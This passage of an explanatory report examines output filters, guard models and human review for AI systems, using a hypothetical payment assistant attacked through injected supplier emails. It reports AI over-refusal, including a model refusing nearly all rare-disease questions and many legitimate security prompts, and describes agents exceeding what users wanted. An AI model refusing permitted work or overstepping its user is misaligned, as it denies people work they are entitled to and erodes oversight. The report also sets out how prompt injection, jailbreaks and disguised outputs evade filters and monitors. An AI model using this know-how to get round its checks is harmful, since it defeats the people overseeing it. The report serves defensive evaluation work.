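| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column understates the models' accuracy on individual policies, because OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. The models did about as well as the much larger gpt-5-thinking, but the tests used ordinary moderation data and had no equivalent of Anthropic's paid attackers. The two companies' figures therefore can't be compared directly.

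OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, particularly for complex risks. The models are also slow and expensive to run on every message. For its Safety Reasoner, OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to select what needs checking, much as Anthropic's cascade does. OpenAI also sometimes sends the answer before the check finishes and intervenes afterwards if needed, which may be acceptable for a chat message but not for a bank transfer.

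Guard models are also vulnerable because they read text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the models write a phrase that higher-priority instructions forbade. The 120b model followed the higher-priority instructions in 73% of cases and the 20b model in 51%, both slightly worse than the general-purpose models they came from. The test measured chat behaviour rather than classification, but an attacker could try something similar against a guard model by hiding an instruction in a supplier's email. The payment company should therefore let the guard model stop a payment but never let its approval override the limits in the payment program.

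## What do output filters cost, and what do they miss?

If the payment company lets a guard model stop payments, the model will also stop some genuine ones. Each false alarm delays a supplier's money or takes up a clerk's time. When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms.

### Why most alerts are false

Attackers manipulate 10 of the payment assistant's 10,000 outputs a day. A filter with a 90% detection rate catches 9 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable outputs. Staff then receive about 109 alerts a day, of which only 9 (8%) are real.

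Precision is the share of alerts that are real. If *π* is the share of outputs that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1−*π*)*f*).

When *π* is 0.1%, raising the detection rate *d* to 100% would increase precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 47%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives the same figures of 8.3% and 47.4% for detectors of deepfake fraud.

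This problem often doesn't show up in tests, because about half of the test examples are harmful. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, used synthetic messages to test a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. A software company paid for the study. In the English test for social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), 95.7% of the service's flags were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, about 18% of flags would be correct at the same detection and false positive rates. Because the sample was small, Tuzhykov also gives a cautious lower limit of 8.3%.

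Prompt injection detectors have the same weakness. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that precision fell from 89% to 7% when the number of harmless inputs per attack rose from 9 to 999, the payment company's ratio. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that had an 88% chance of scoring a random attacked run above a random harmless one. When 2% of runs were attacked, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacked, only one alert in 250 would be true.

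Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. At the 2% attack rate, that detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were deliberately difficult. The payment company therefore needs to measure false positives on its own invoices, including unusual but genuine ones, such as an invoice showing a supplier's new bank details.

### What a higher threshold gains and loses

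Raising a filter's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The table gives invented rates for the payment filter at four thresholds and assumes that each missed manipulation costs €2,000. In one cost column, a clerk checks every alert for €1 and always decides correctly. In the other, the filter blocks payments without a check, and each wrongly blocked payment costs €20 in delays and complaints.

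| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Missed per day | False alarms per day | Precision | Daily cost with a clerk | Daily cost of automatic blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 500 | 2% | €1,500 | €11,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 1 | 100 | 8% | €2,100 | €4,000 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 | 41% | €6,000 | €6,200 |
| Very high | 40% | 0.01% | 6 | 1 | 80% | €12,000 | €12,000 |

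If a clerk reviews the alerts, the low threshold costs least, even though 98% of the alerts are false. If the filter blocks outputs automatically, the medium threshold is best. Low precision is therefore acceptable when a mistake costs little to correct, but the comparison assumes the clerk still pays attention after hundreds of false alarms.

Some filters don't work well at any threshold. *PromptShield* (2025) found that PromptGuard, a popular detector, caught 22.8% of attacks while wrongly flagging about 3% of harmless inputs, and describes it as unsuitable for practical use at that rate. At the payment company, it would catch about two attacks and raise 300 false alarms a day.

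Shire and Kim trained three kinds of detector and tried every threshold on each. No threshold met both of their targets, an F1 score of at least 95% and a false positive rate of at most 10% on harmless prompts about security topics, taken from public collections. One detector scored above 98% on ordinary test data but still flagged about a third of those prompts. Training on extra harmless examples that looked like attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but had much less effect on the prompts from public collections.

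A threshold also doesn't transfer reliably from one version of a filter to the next. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times with different random starting points, the threshold that worked best in validation ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The company would therefore have to choose a new threshold after each update, before seeing the traffic. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) instead sets its 1% false positive threshold on the same harmless examples it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

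### Over-blocking in security and medicine

*PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its guard model intercepted 3.7% to 5.1% of users' messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of answers when tested on harmless everyday text. These rates are much higher than the 0.05% in Anthropic's trial on real traffic, but the filters cover different risks. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several defences and finds that they consistently refuse more harmless prompts when the wording is ambiguous. One defence refused over half of the ambiguous prompts when used with Google's Gemma model.

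Security work produces many such prompts because defenders have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which students defended live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs.

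Models refused more often when the prompt said the work was authorised (21.8%, compared with 11.6% for other prompts). This could be because students mentioned authorisation when the task was sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from the same prompts and tried again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often make false claims of authorisation.

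The study used models from 2024 and measured the models' own refusals, not a separate filter's. It also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to current filters. The problem remains, though, because neither a model nor a filter can check from the prompt alone whether someone is authorised.

There is newer evidence from medicine. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Fable 5 after its return in July 2026, along with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5:

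| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 | Highest refusal rate among the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, text only) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| RareBench (rare disease diagnosis) | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0.0% |

The MedQA refusals were mostly about basic science, such as anatomy and pharmacology. On RareBench, the model had to suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the refused questions more neutrally, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115. Refusals were most common in a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders. The paper presents the breakdown by collection as coming from the original wording, but its percentages add up to about 1,011 refusals, so they probably come from the reworded questions.

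Anthropic's biology classifier is a likely cause of the refusals, but Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't confirm this. They asked each question only once in each wording. They also found no sign that Opus 4.8 had answered in Fable 5's place, so a doctor using the model in the same way would have received no answer. Anthropic says it is working to reduce the safeguards' false positives.

Other medical tests give much lower rates. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Fable 5 refused 3 of 610 mental health conversations. Opus 5 refused 10, mainly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests written in a clinician's voice. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions to a robot carer, and Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. A hospital could therefore learn little about its own use from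 a single refusal rate for "medicine".

### How an average can hide a profession

According to Okonkwo and colleagues, Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is compatible with a 99% refusal rate on one medical task if few users perform it.

The refusal rate within one profession can be as high as the average refusal rate divided by that profession's share of traffic, which happens when nobody else is refused. If the average is 0.05% and the profession accounts for 0.1% of traffic, the maximum is 50%. If security staff made up 0.1% of traffic and had 12.2% of their requests refused, they would add only about 0.012 percentage points to the average.

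The average refusal rate can also fall when the filter hasn't changed, for example if biologists stop using a model because it keeps refusing their questions. Vendors could avoid both problems by publishing refusal rates for particular professions and tasks, measured on real traffic and on a fixed set of harmless requests.

### Errors in different languages

Tuzhykov's test found a false positive rate of 1.3% in English and 4.3% in original Ukrainian text. The difference may be due to chance, because there were only seven false positives in Ukrainian. The rate was 0.8% on English messages translated into Ukrainian. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused no medical questions in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall.

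Outside English, missed harm may be a larger problem than false alarms. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation service caught 59.7% of unsafe prompts in English but only 29.4% in Southeast Asian languages. *SingGuard* (2026) found that several guard models achieve high precision in other languages by flagging very little. A company with few false alarms on Thai or Vietnamese traffic should therefore check the filter's detection rate before concluding that it works well.

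### Delay and computing cost

If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, a filter that checks only finished answers keeps the user waiting ten seconds for a 500-token answer, plus the time for the check. A streaming filter avoids most of this wait. An agent is harder to speed up because the filter has to approve each risky tool call before it runs. If each check takes half a second, a task with 40 such calls takes 20 seconds longer.

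A half-second delay doesn't matter for an invoice due next week, but a false alarm can hold up the payment until a clerk returns to work.

The amount of computing a filter needs depends on how much text it reads and writes. Sharma and colleagues estimated this for the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers by counting the tokens each classifier would process in 1,000 real exchanges. Their output classifier only returns a score, whereas a guard model that reasons before deciding also has to generate its reasoning. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip, cites an Anthropic estimate that its newer classifiers add roughly 1% extra computing.

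A filter's percentage cost on chatbot traffic may not apply to the payment assistant. If a supplier's email has 2,000 tokens and the proposed payment has 50, filtering both means processing 41 times as much text as filtering the payment alone. The company can save money by leaving out the email, but the filter then can't check where a new account number came from.

### What a single output doesn't reveal

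Even with the email, the filter may be unable to tell a false payment instruction from a genuine one. A fraudulent proposal can have a real supplier's name, a plausible amount and a valid account number. The filter can't confirm from the text alone that the account belongs to the supplier, and the attacker may have written all of that text. Ho and colleagues also recommend checking transfer requests against company records or calling back to confirm them, and a better classifier can't replace those checks.

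Harm can also be spread over several outputs. The payment program holds any payment above €15,000 for approval, so four payments of €12,000 to the same thief would each pass that check. A €20,000 daily limit for new accounts would let through only one of them a day. Text often has no comparable total to limit. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person can request harmless pieces of a harmful program in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. The person needs to know how the pieces fit, which limits the danger from novices but not from experts.

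Other information is harmful only when certain people use it. An explanation of how malware survives a restart helps defenders remove it and criminals improve it. The filter receives the same text in both cases. An organisation can partly solve this by verifying users' identities and giving trusted groups different limits, but it then depends on those users keeping their accounts secure.

Filters can misjudge who is speaking within a text. The service that Tuzhykov tested caught 95.1% of messages from people committing fraud or abuse, but only 63.6% of third-party reports of harm. The main test did not use the API's setting for such reports, so missing context may explain some of the gap.

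### Can any filter catch everything?

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter that judges meaning can be perfect. Their first argument concerns computer code and uses Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs behave like malware and others don't, so no algorithm can identify malware correctly in every case. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but virus detection has proved difficult on real ones too.

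The second argument covers any text of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, and that the user chooses the transformation and can undo it, while the filter has no access to that choice. A harmful text counts as equally harmful once transformed, because the user can recover the original.

A filter that never lets harm through would have to block everything. Some reversible transformation can turn a forbidden text into any text the filter allows, so filtering can't rule out that an allowed text is a forbidden one in disguise.

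The proof requires a filter to be certain, but practical filters work with probabilities. A soup recipe could in theory be a coded recipe for poison, but it almost never is, so a filter that lets it through will almost always be right. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that models may not follow complicated transformations accurately. In Anthropic's tests, disguising the answers made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions. This part of the proof applies only to filters that judge the output alone, so it doesn't cover the exchange classifier, which also reads the prompt.

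Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* on the assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles are quick to create but can be solved only through a long series of calculations. If a prompt hides a harmful instruction in one, a powerful model has time to solve it, but a filter that runs much faster does not.

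Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. It is realistic to assume the filter is faster, since companies want filters that cost less to run than the model.

Their theorem about outputs is stronger in that it holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. They show that for every model there is another of similar speed whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. "Harmful" here means harmful by a standard that neither the model nor the filter can consult. That could describe a complex business plan whose bad effects emerge only when somebody carries it out, but it doesn't fit a payment to the wrong account well, because the company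 can check the payment against its records.

Both theorems show that such models can exist, but not that any of today's models are among them. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their prompt theorem may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million in cryptocurrency through a flaw that people had considered theoretical. This is a good reason to distrust any vendor that promises a perfect filter. But the theorems don't include a detection rate for a particular filter against real attackers, and they concern filters outside the model. Anthropic's linear probe reads numbers computed inside the model, so the proofs neither show that it works nor rule it out.

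### The value of an imperfect filter

Adaptive attacks have defeated deployed filters. A filter may still be worthwhile if it makes attacks slower or easier to notice. Glukhov and colleagues accept that machine learning can make defences harder to bypass.

Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers in Anthropic's paid tests found four jailbreaks for the older classifiers that worked on all eight weapons questions. The attackers said these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. A single case can't establish the usual time, and a technique that took 100 hours to discover may take a few minutes to copy once it is published.

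Failed attempts can also warn the defender. In the overnight attack on the payment assistant, three of the 150 emails succeeded. If a filter caught half of all manipulated outputs and its decisions were independent, it would have had an 87.5% chance of flagging at least one of the three. At a 90% detection rate, the chance would have been 99.9%. The real chance may be lower, because a filter that misses one email will probably miss others with similar wording.

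The alert would still be one of about a hundred that day, so staff might need something like the rule about shared account numbers to pick it out. Responders could then use one confirmed alert to find the payments the filter had missed.

How much a filter hinders an attacker also depends on whether the attacker can use another model. Someone who wants help writing malware can switch to a model without safeguards. Campbell and colleagues point out that defenders often have to use the filtered one. The case for strict filtering is therefore strongest when a model has dangerous abilities that freely available models lack. A thief who wants money from the payment company can't switch models, because the attack has to work on the assistant the company uses.

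## Can human reviewers catch bad outputs before they do harm?

When a filter refers a doubtful payment to a clerk, the clerk can phone the supplier to ask whether the bank details have changed, which a filter that only reads text can't do. But a busy clerk who trusts the assistant may approve the payment without calling, in which case the review only delays the payment.

### Which outputs should go to a person

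The payment company can't ask a person about all 10,000 outputs a day, so it has to choose them by what would happen if they were wrong:

- Irreversible outputs, such as a transfer to an account the company has never paid before. The bank may be unable to recover the money.
- Costly outputs, such as any payment above €15,000.
- Legally significant outputs, such as the rejection of a job application or a statement about a customer's right to a refund.
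- Outputs that a filter has flagged, whatever their value.

Like the limits on amounts, these rules belong in the payment program's code, where an injected instruction can't change them.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sorts its actions in a similar way. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier checks risky actions in place of the user. Reading a file needs no check because it changes nothing. Edits to files inside the project need none either, because programmers can inspect and undo them later. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including running programs, fetching web pages and changing files outside the project. A company could use the same division to decide which actions a person should review.

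Among the common arrangements, only approval beforehand can prevent a particular loss, but it slows the work. Many organisations also sample outputs after they have taken effect. Sampling causes no delay, but it suits only outputs that can still be corrected, and it usually misses rare attacks. If 10 of a day's 10,000 outputs are manipulated and a clerk checks 100 at random, the clerk has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one of the 10. The clerk would have to check about 2,600 to have a 95% chance. Sampling works much better for common errors. If 5% of invoice summaries are wrong, a random sample of 100 summaries will contain about five wrong ones.

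Letting a person stop the whole system also limits how long a fault lasts. Microsoft warns that a gap in a classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. The payment assistant produces about 20 more outputs in the three minutes a clerk might spend reviewing one. A clerk who finds a fraudulent payment should therefore be able to pause the payment queue at once, without asking a manager.

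### The workload

With the medium threshold described earlier, the payment filter raises about 109 alerts a day, which take about 5.5 hours to review at three minutes each. Reviewing all 10,000 outputs would take 500 hours and require more than 60 clerks working eight hours a day.

The 109 alerts include 9 of the 10 manipulated outputs. If the clerk recognises all nine, finding each one takes an average of 36 minutes. Without the filter, finding each of the ten would take an average of 50 hours. The filter makes review practical, but the clerk never sees the one manipulated output it misses.

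Three minutes is enough to compare an account number with the supplier records, but probably not to phone the supplier. If 20 of the alerts also need a ten-minute call, the daily total rises to almost nine hours, which is too much for one clerk.

### What experiments show about automation bias

These figures hold only if the clerk recognises a bad payment when shown one. Experiments, mostly with doctors, suggest that people often miss errors in a machine's suggestions.

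*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still dropped from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

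Dratsch and colleagues made up the suggestions, and a hospital would probably not accept an error rate as high as 12 in 40. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that used answers from a real language model. Each of 46 dermatology physicians got 16 questions, which they first answered alone. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

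The assistant raised physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

The sources seem to explain much of the difference. When physicians thought that no source supported the assistant's wrong answer, 23 of 25 kept their own. When at least one source seemed to support it, only 8 of 23 did. The groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Still, a reviewer may easily take a citation as proof that somebody has checked the answer.

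Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They assessed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

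*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much smaller effects in a randomised trial where pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. They corrected an earlier mistake in 477 assessments (9.1%), while adopting an AI error did harm in only 12 (0.2%).

The two rates differ partly because they have different denominators. The 0.2% is a share of all assessments, including the great majority in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. On the same basis, the 17 abandoned answers in Chanda and colleagues' experiment would be only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. If the pathology AI had been wrong in 5% of the assessments, the 12 harmful cases would be about 5% of those. That would still be far below 35%, so automation bias probably varies a lot with the task and the way the AI presents its answer.

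A security team needs to know what share of bad outputs reviewers catch. The doctors' average accuracy and the share of all decisions that went wrong don't measure this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is hard to check. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a new account number alone whose account it is.

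### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The analysis expresses differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

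People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but slightly worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). So an organisation that wanted only the highest average score would often have done better using only the AI or only the person.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same researchers' experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

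This matters when designing a review, because a clerk who reads only the assistant's proposal probably knows less about it than the assistant does. Letting the clerk see the supplier records and make a phone call provides information the assistant lacks, which makes the task more like the bird pictures than the hotel reviews.

The analysis is a limited guide to security because its experiments vary widely, few involved the kind of language model that companies use today, and average scores mostly give all mistakes equal weight. Suppose a clerk wrongly delays three genuine payments and stops one fraudulent transfer of €16,000. The clerk has made three mistakes to correct one, so accuracy falls, but if each delay costs €20, the company is nearly €16,000 better off.

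*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three later trials with language models that support the main finding. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial, doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that an AI opinion helped doctors whether it was a first or a second opinion, but the doctors and the AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

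### How often developers approve an agent's requests

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic believes many users approve them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most requests are safe and a careful reviewer should approve them. The table shows four invented reviewers who receive the same requests, 1% of which are dangerous.

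| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Careful but a little too strict | 100% | 2% | 97% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99% |

Two of these reviewers approve requests at the same rate, but one stops every dangerous request and the other stops almost none. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which requests were dangerous.

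Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task. This shows that users will object when they read something closely. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates measure different things.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic did know the right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

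Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Of the 116 that it allowed, the testers rejected just six.

The study is strong evidence that people can overlook even an obvious danger in a long series of harmless requests. The exact rate may not apply elsewhere, because the testers worked in a test environment with no code or data of their own to lose and might have read more carefully on a real project. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product, to support a decision to replace most of the requests with its classifier.

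In Anthropic's data on real use, among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the comparison leaves out sessions that weren't flagged.

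In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic accepts that someone who checks every action carefully might be worse off with the classifier, and in its later post it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. The experiment therefore supports using the classifier in place of people's hurried approvals of routine commands, but gives no reason to remove people from the few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

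### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The report cited academic works that don't exist and, as Paoli (2025) reports in Fortune, included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. No attacker was involved, and an outsider found the errors after the report had passed through Deloitte and the department had published it.

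In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said staff had used AI tools near the end of the project for two publishing tasks, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. Deloitte said all team members had received training, including on checking outputs against source materials. Staff had reviewed the outputs and corrected some errors but missed others.

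Deloitte's chief executive gave a less favourable account in her October apology, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if staff looked at the text but skipped some of the required checks. Either way, the firm had the training and policy that many organisations would consider sufficient.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors. He found up to 20, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The first was a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge knew her field and had never heard of the book, so he was immediately suspicious.

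A Deloitte reviewer without that knowledge would have seen a real professor's name, a plausible title, a real publisher and page numbers in the right format. Reading the footnote more slowly would not have helped, because it contained no visible mistake. The reviewer needed the evidence behind it:

- For each book or article, an entry in a library catalogue or on the publisher's website.
- For the quotation, the relevant paragraph of the judgment.
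- For each claim that relied on a source, the page that was supposed to support it.

Checking citations against a catalogue would not have caught every problem. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) includes a journalist's complaint that Deloitte had given the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited the article for a point it did not make. A reviewer would have had to open the article to find the second problem.

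Software could have found some of the errors more cheaply. Deloitte had given the AI tool a complete list of sources along with the draft citations. If the invented books were not on that list, a simple comparison with the finished footnotes would have revealed them. The rest could have been checked by hand. At ten minutes each, even 200 references would take about 33 hours, a small cost on a contract of this size.

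Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment, A$97,587, and maintained that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected. It corrected the report in September 2025 after an internal review led by its chief risk officer. Another corrected version replaced that one in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

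Deloitte later had similar trouble in Western Australia with a report on merging three universities. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, relaying an investigation by The Guardian, describes invented references and arithmetic errors. One table gave a total of $399 million for costs that add up to $659 million. It is not clear that AI caused this error, but a reviewer could have found it quickly by checking the addition.

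### Giving reviewers independent evidence

Attackers can also mislead the reviewer, since anyone who can steer a model's output may be able to steer its explanation too. The clerk therefore needs information that the assistant didn't write or choose. For a change of bank details, the screen should show the original email, the phone number the company already had for the supplier, and the account number in the supplier records next to the proposed one. It should leave out the assistant's remark that the supplier "has confirmed the change", or at least show it last.

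Explanations from the AI don't seem to solve the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Anthropic removes the coding agent's explanations before its classifier assesses an action, so that a persuasive but wrong reason can't influence the decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. People may respond differently, but the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also did worse when a wrong answer seemed well supported.

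Ratings from other models may help reviewers catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors inserted deliberately. Physicians in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other companies' models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

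The effect could therefore be large or very small, and the trial can't show whether the general figure or the traffic light caused it. A traffic light has another weakness for the payment company, because other models given the same email can't determine who owns the account.

Another approach is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues showing that this approach, called cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance on AI. For example, a clerk might have to enter the account number from the supplier records before seeing the assistant's proposal. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had already committed to an answer, and many still abandoned it when the assistant's sources looked convincing. Cognitive forcing probably helps most when reviewers have good evidence of their own.

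### Sending fewer requests

In the earlier comparison, the low filter threshold was cheapest, assuming clerks always decide correctly. It catches 9.5 manipulated outputs a day and the medium threshold catches 9, so a small drop in the clerks' attention cancels the difference.

Suppose clerks recognise 90% of the manipulated payments when they have 109 alerts a day, but 80% when they have about 510. They then stop 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 manipulated payments a day with the medium threshold and 9.5 × 0.8 = 7.6 with the low one. At the earlier costs of €2,000 per missed manipulation and €1 per check, the medium threshold costs about €3,900 a day and the low one about €5,300.

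Too many permission requests can also lead people to turn off review. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed the requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can run almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off entirely. In its new setting, Claude Code tries a safer approach when the classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user about each action.

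The payment company could reduce requests without weakening the check. If a supplier sends four invoices with the same new account number, the clerk needs to verify the number only once, and the program can then apply the decision to all four.

### Testing the reviewers

The company can measure how often its clerks catch bad payments by planting test payments, which should look like real attacks. The program must cancel each one whatever the clerk decides. Anthropic took a similar precaution in its experiment by changing only the text that testers saw.

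A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often a clerk catches bad outputs. If the clerk catches 8 out of 10, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If the clerk catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. At two tests a day, the company would need 50 working days to run 100 tests, but they would add only six minutes to each day's work.

Planted errors may also keep clerks alert, because clerks see bad payments more often. But the results depend on the quality of the tests. A clerk who spots every misspelt company name may still approve a well-made fraud, and clerks may learn to recognise the tests if the company always takes them from the same template.

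### Adding a second reviewer

If each clerk catches 60% of manipulated payments and their mistakes are independent, two clerks together catch

1 − (1−0.6)² = 84%.

Two clerks' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If both read the same convincing email and neither phones the supplier, the second clerk may add almost nothing. Someone who knows that a colleague will also check may also take less care. The second clerk should decide without seeing the first decision, and preferably use different evidence.

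Two honest reviewers can disagree quite often. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people separately judged 60 test cases from an AI application. They agreed on 50 of them, or 83.3%. Some agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa was 0.359, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 44 cases. The two people were therefore much less consistent than 83.3% suggests.

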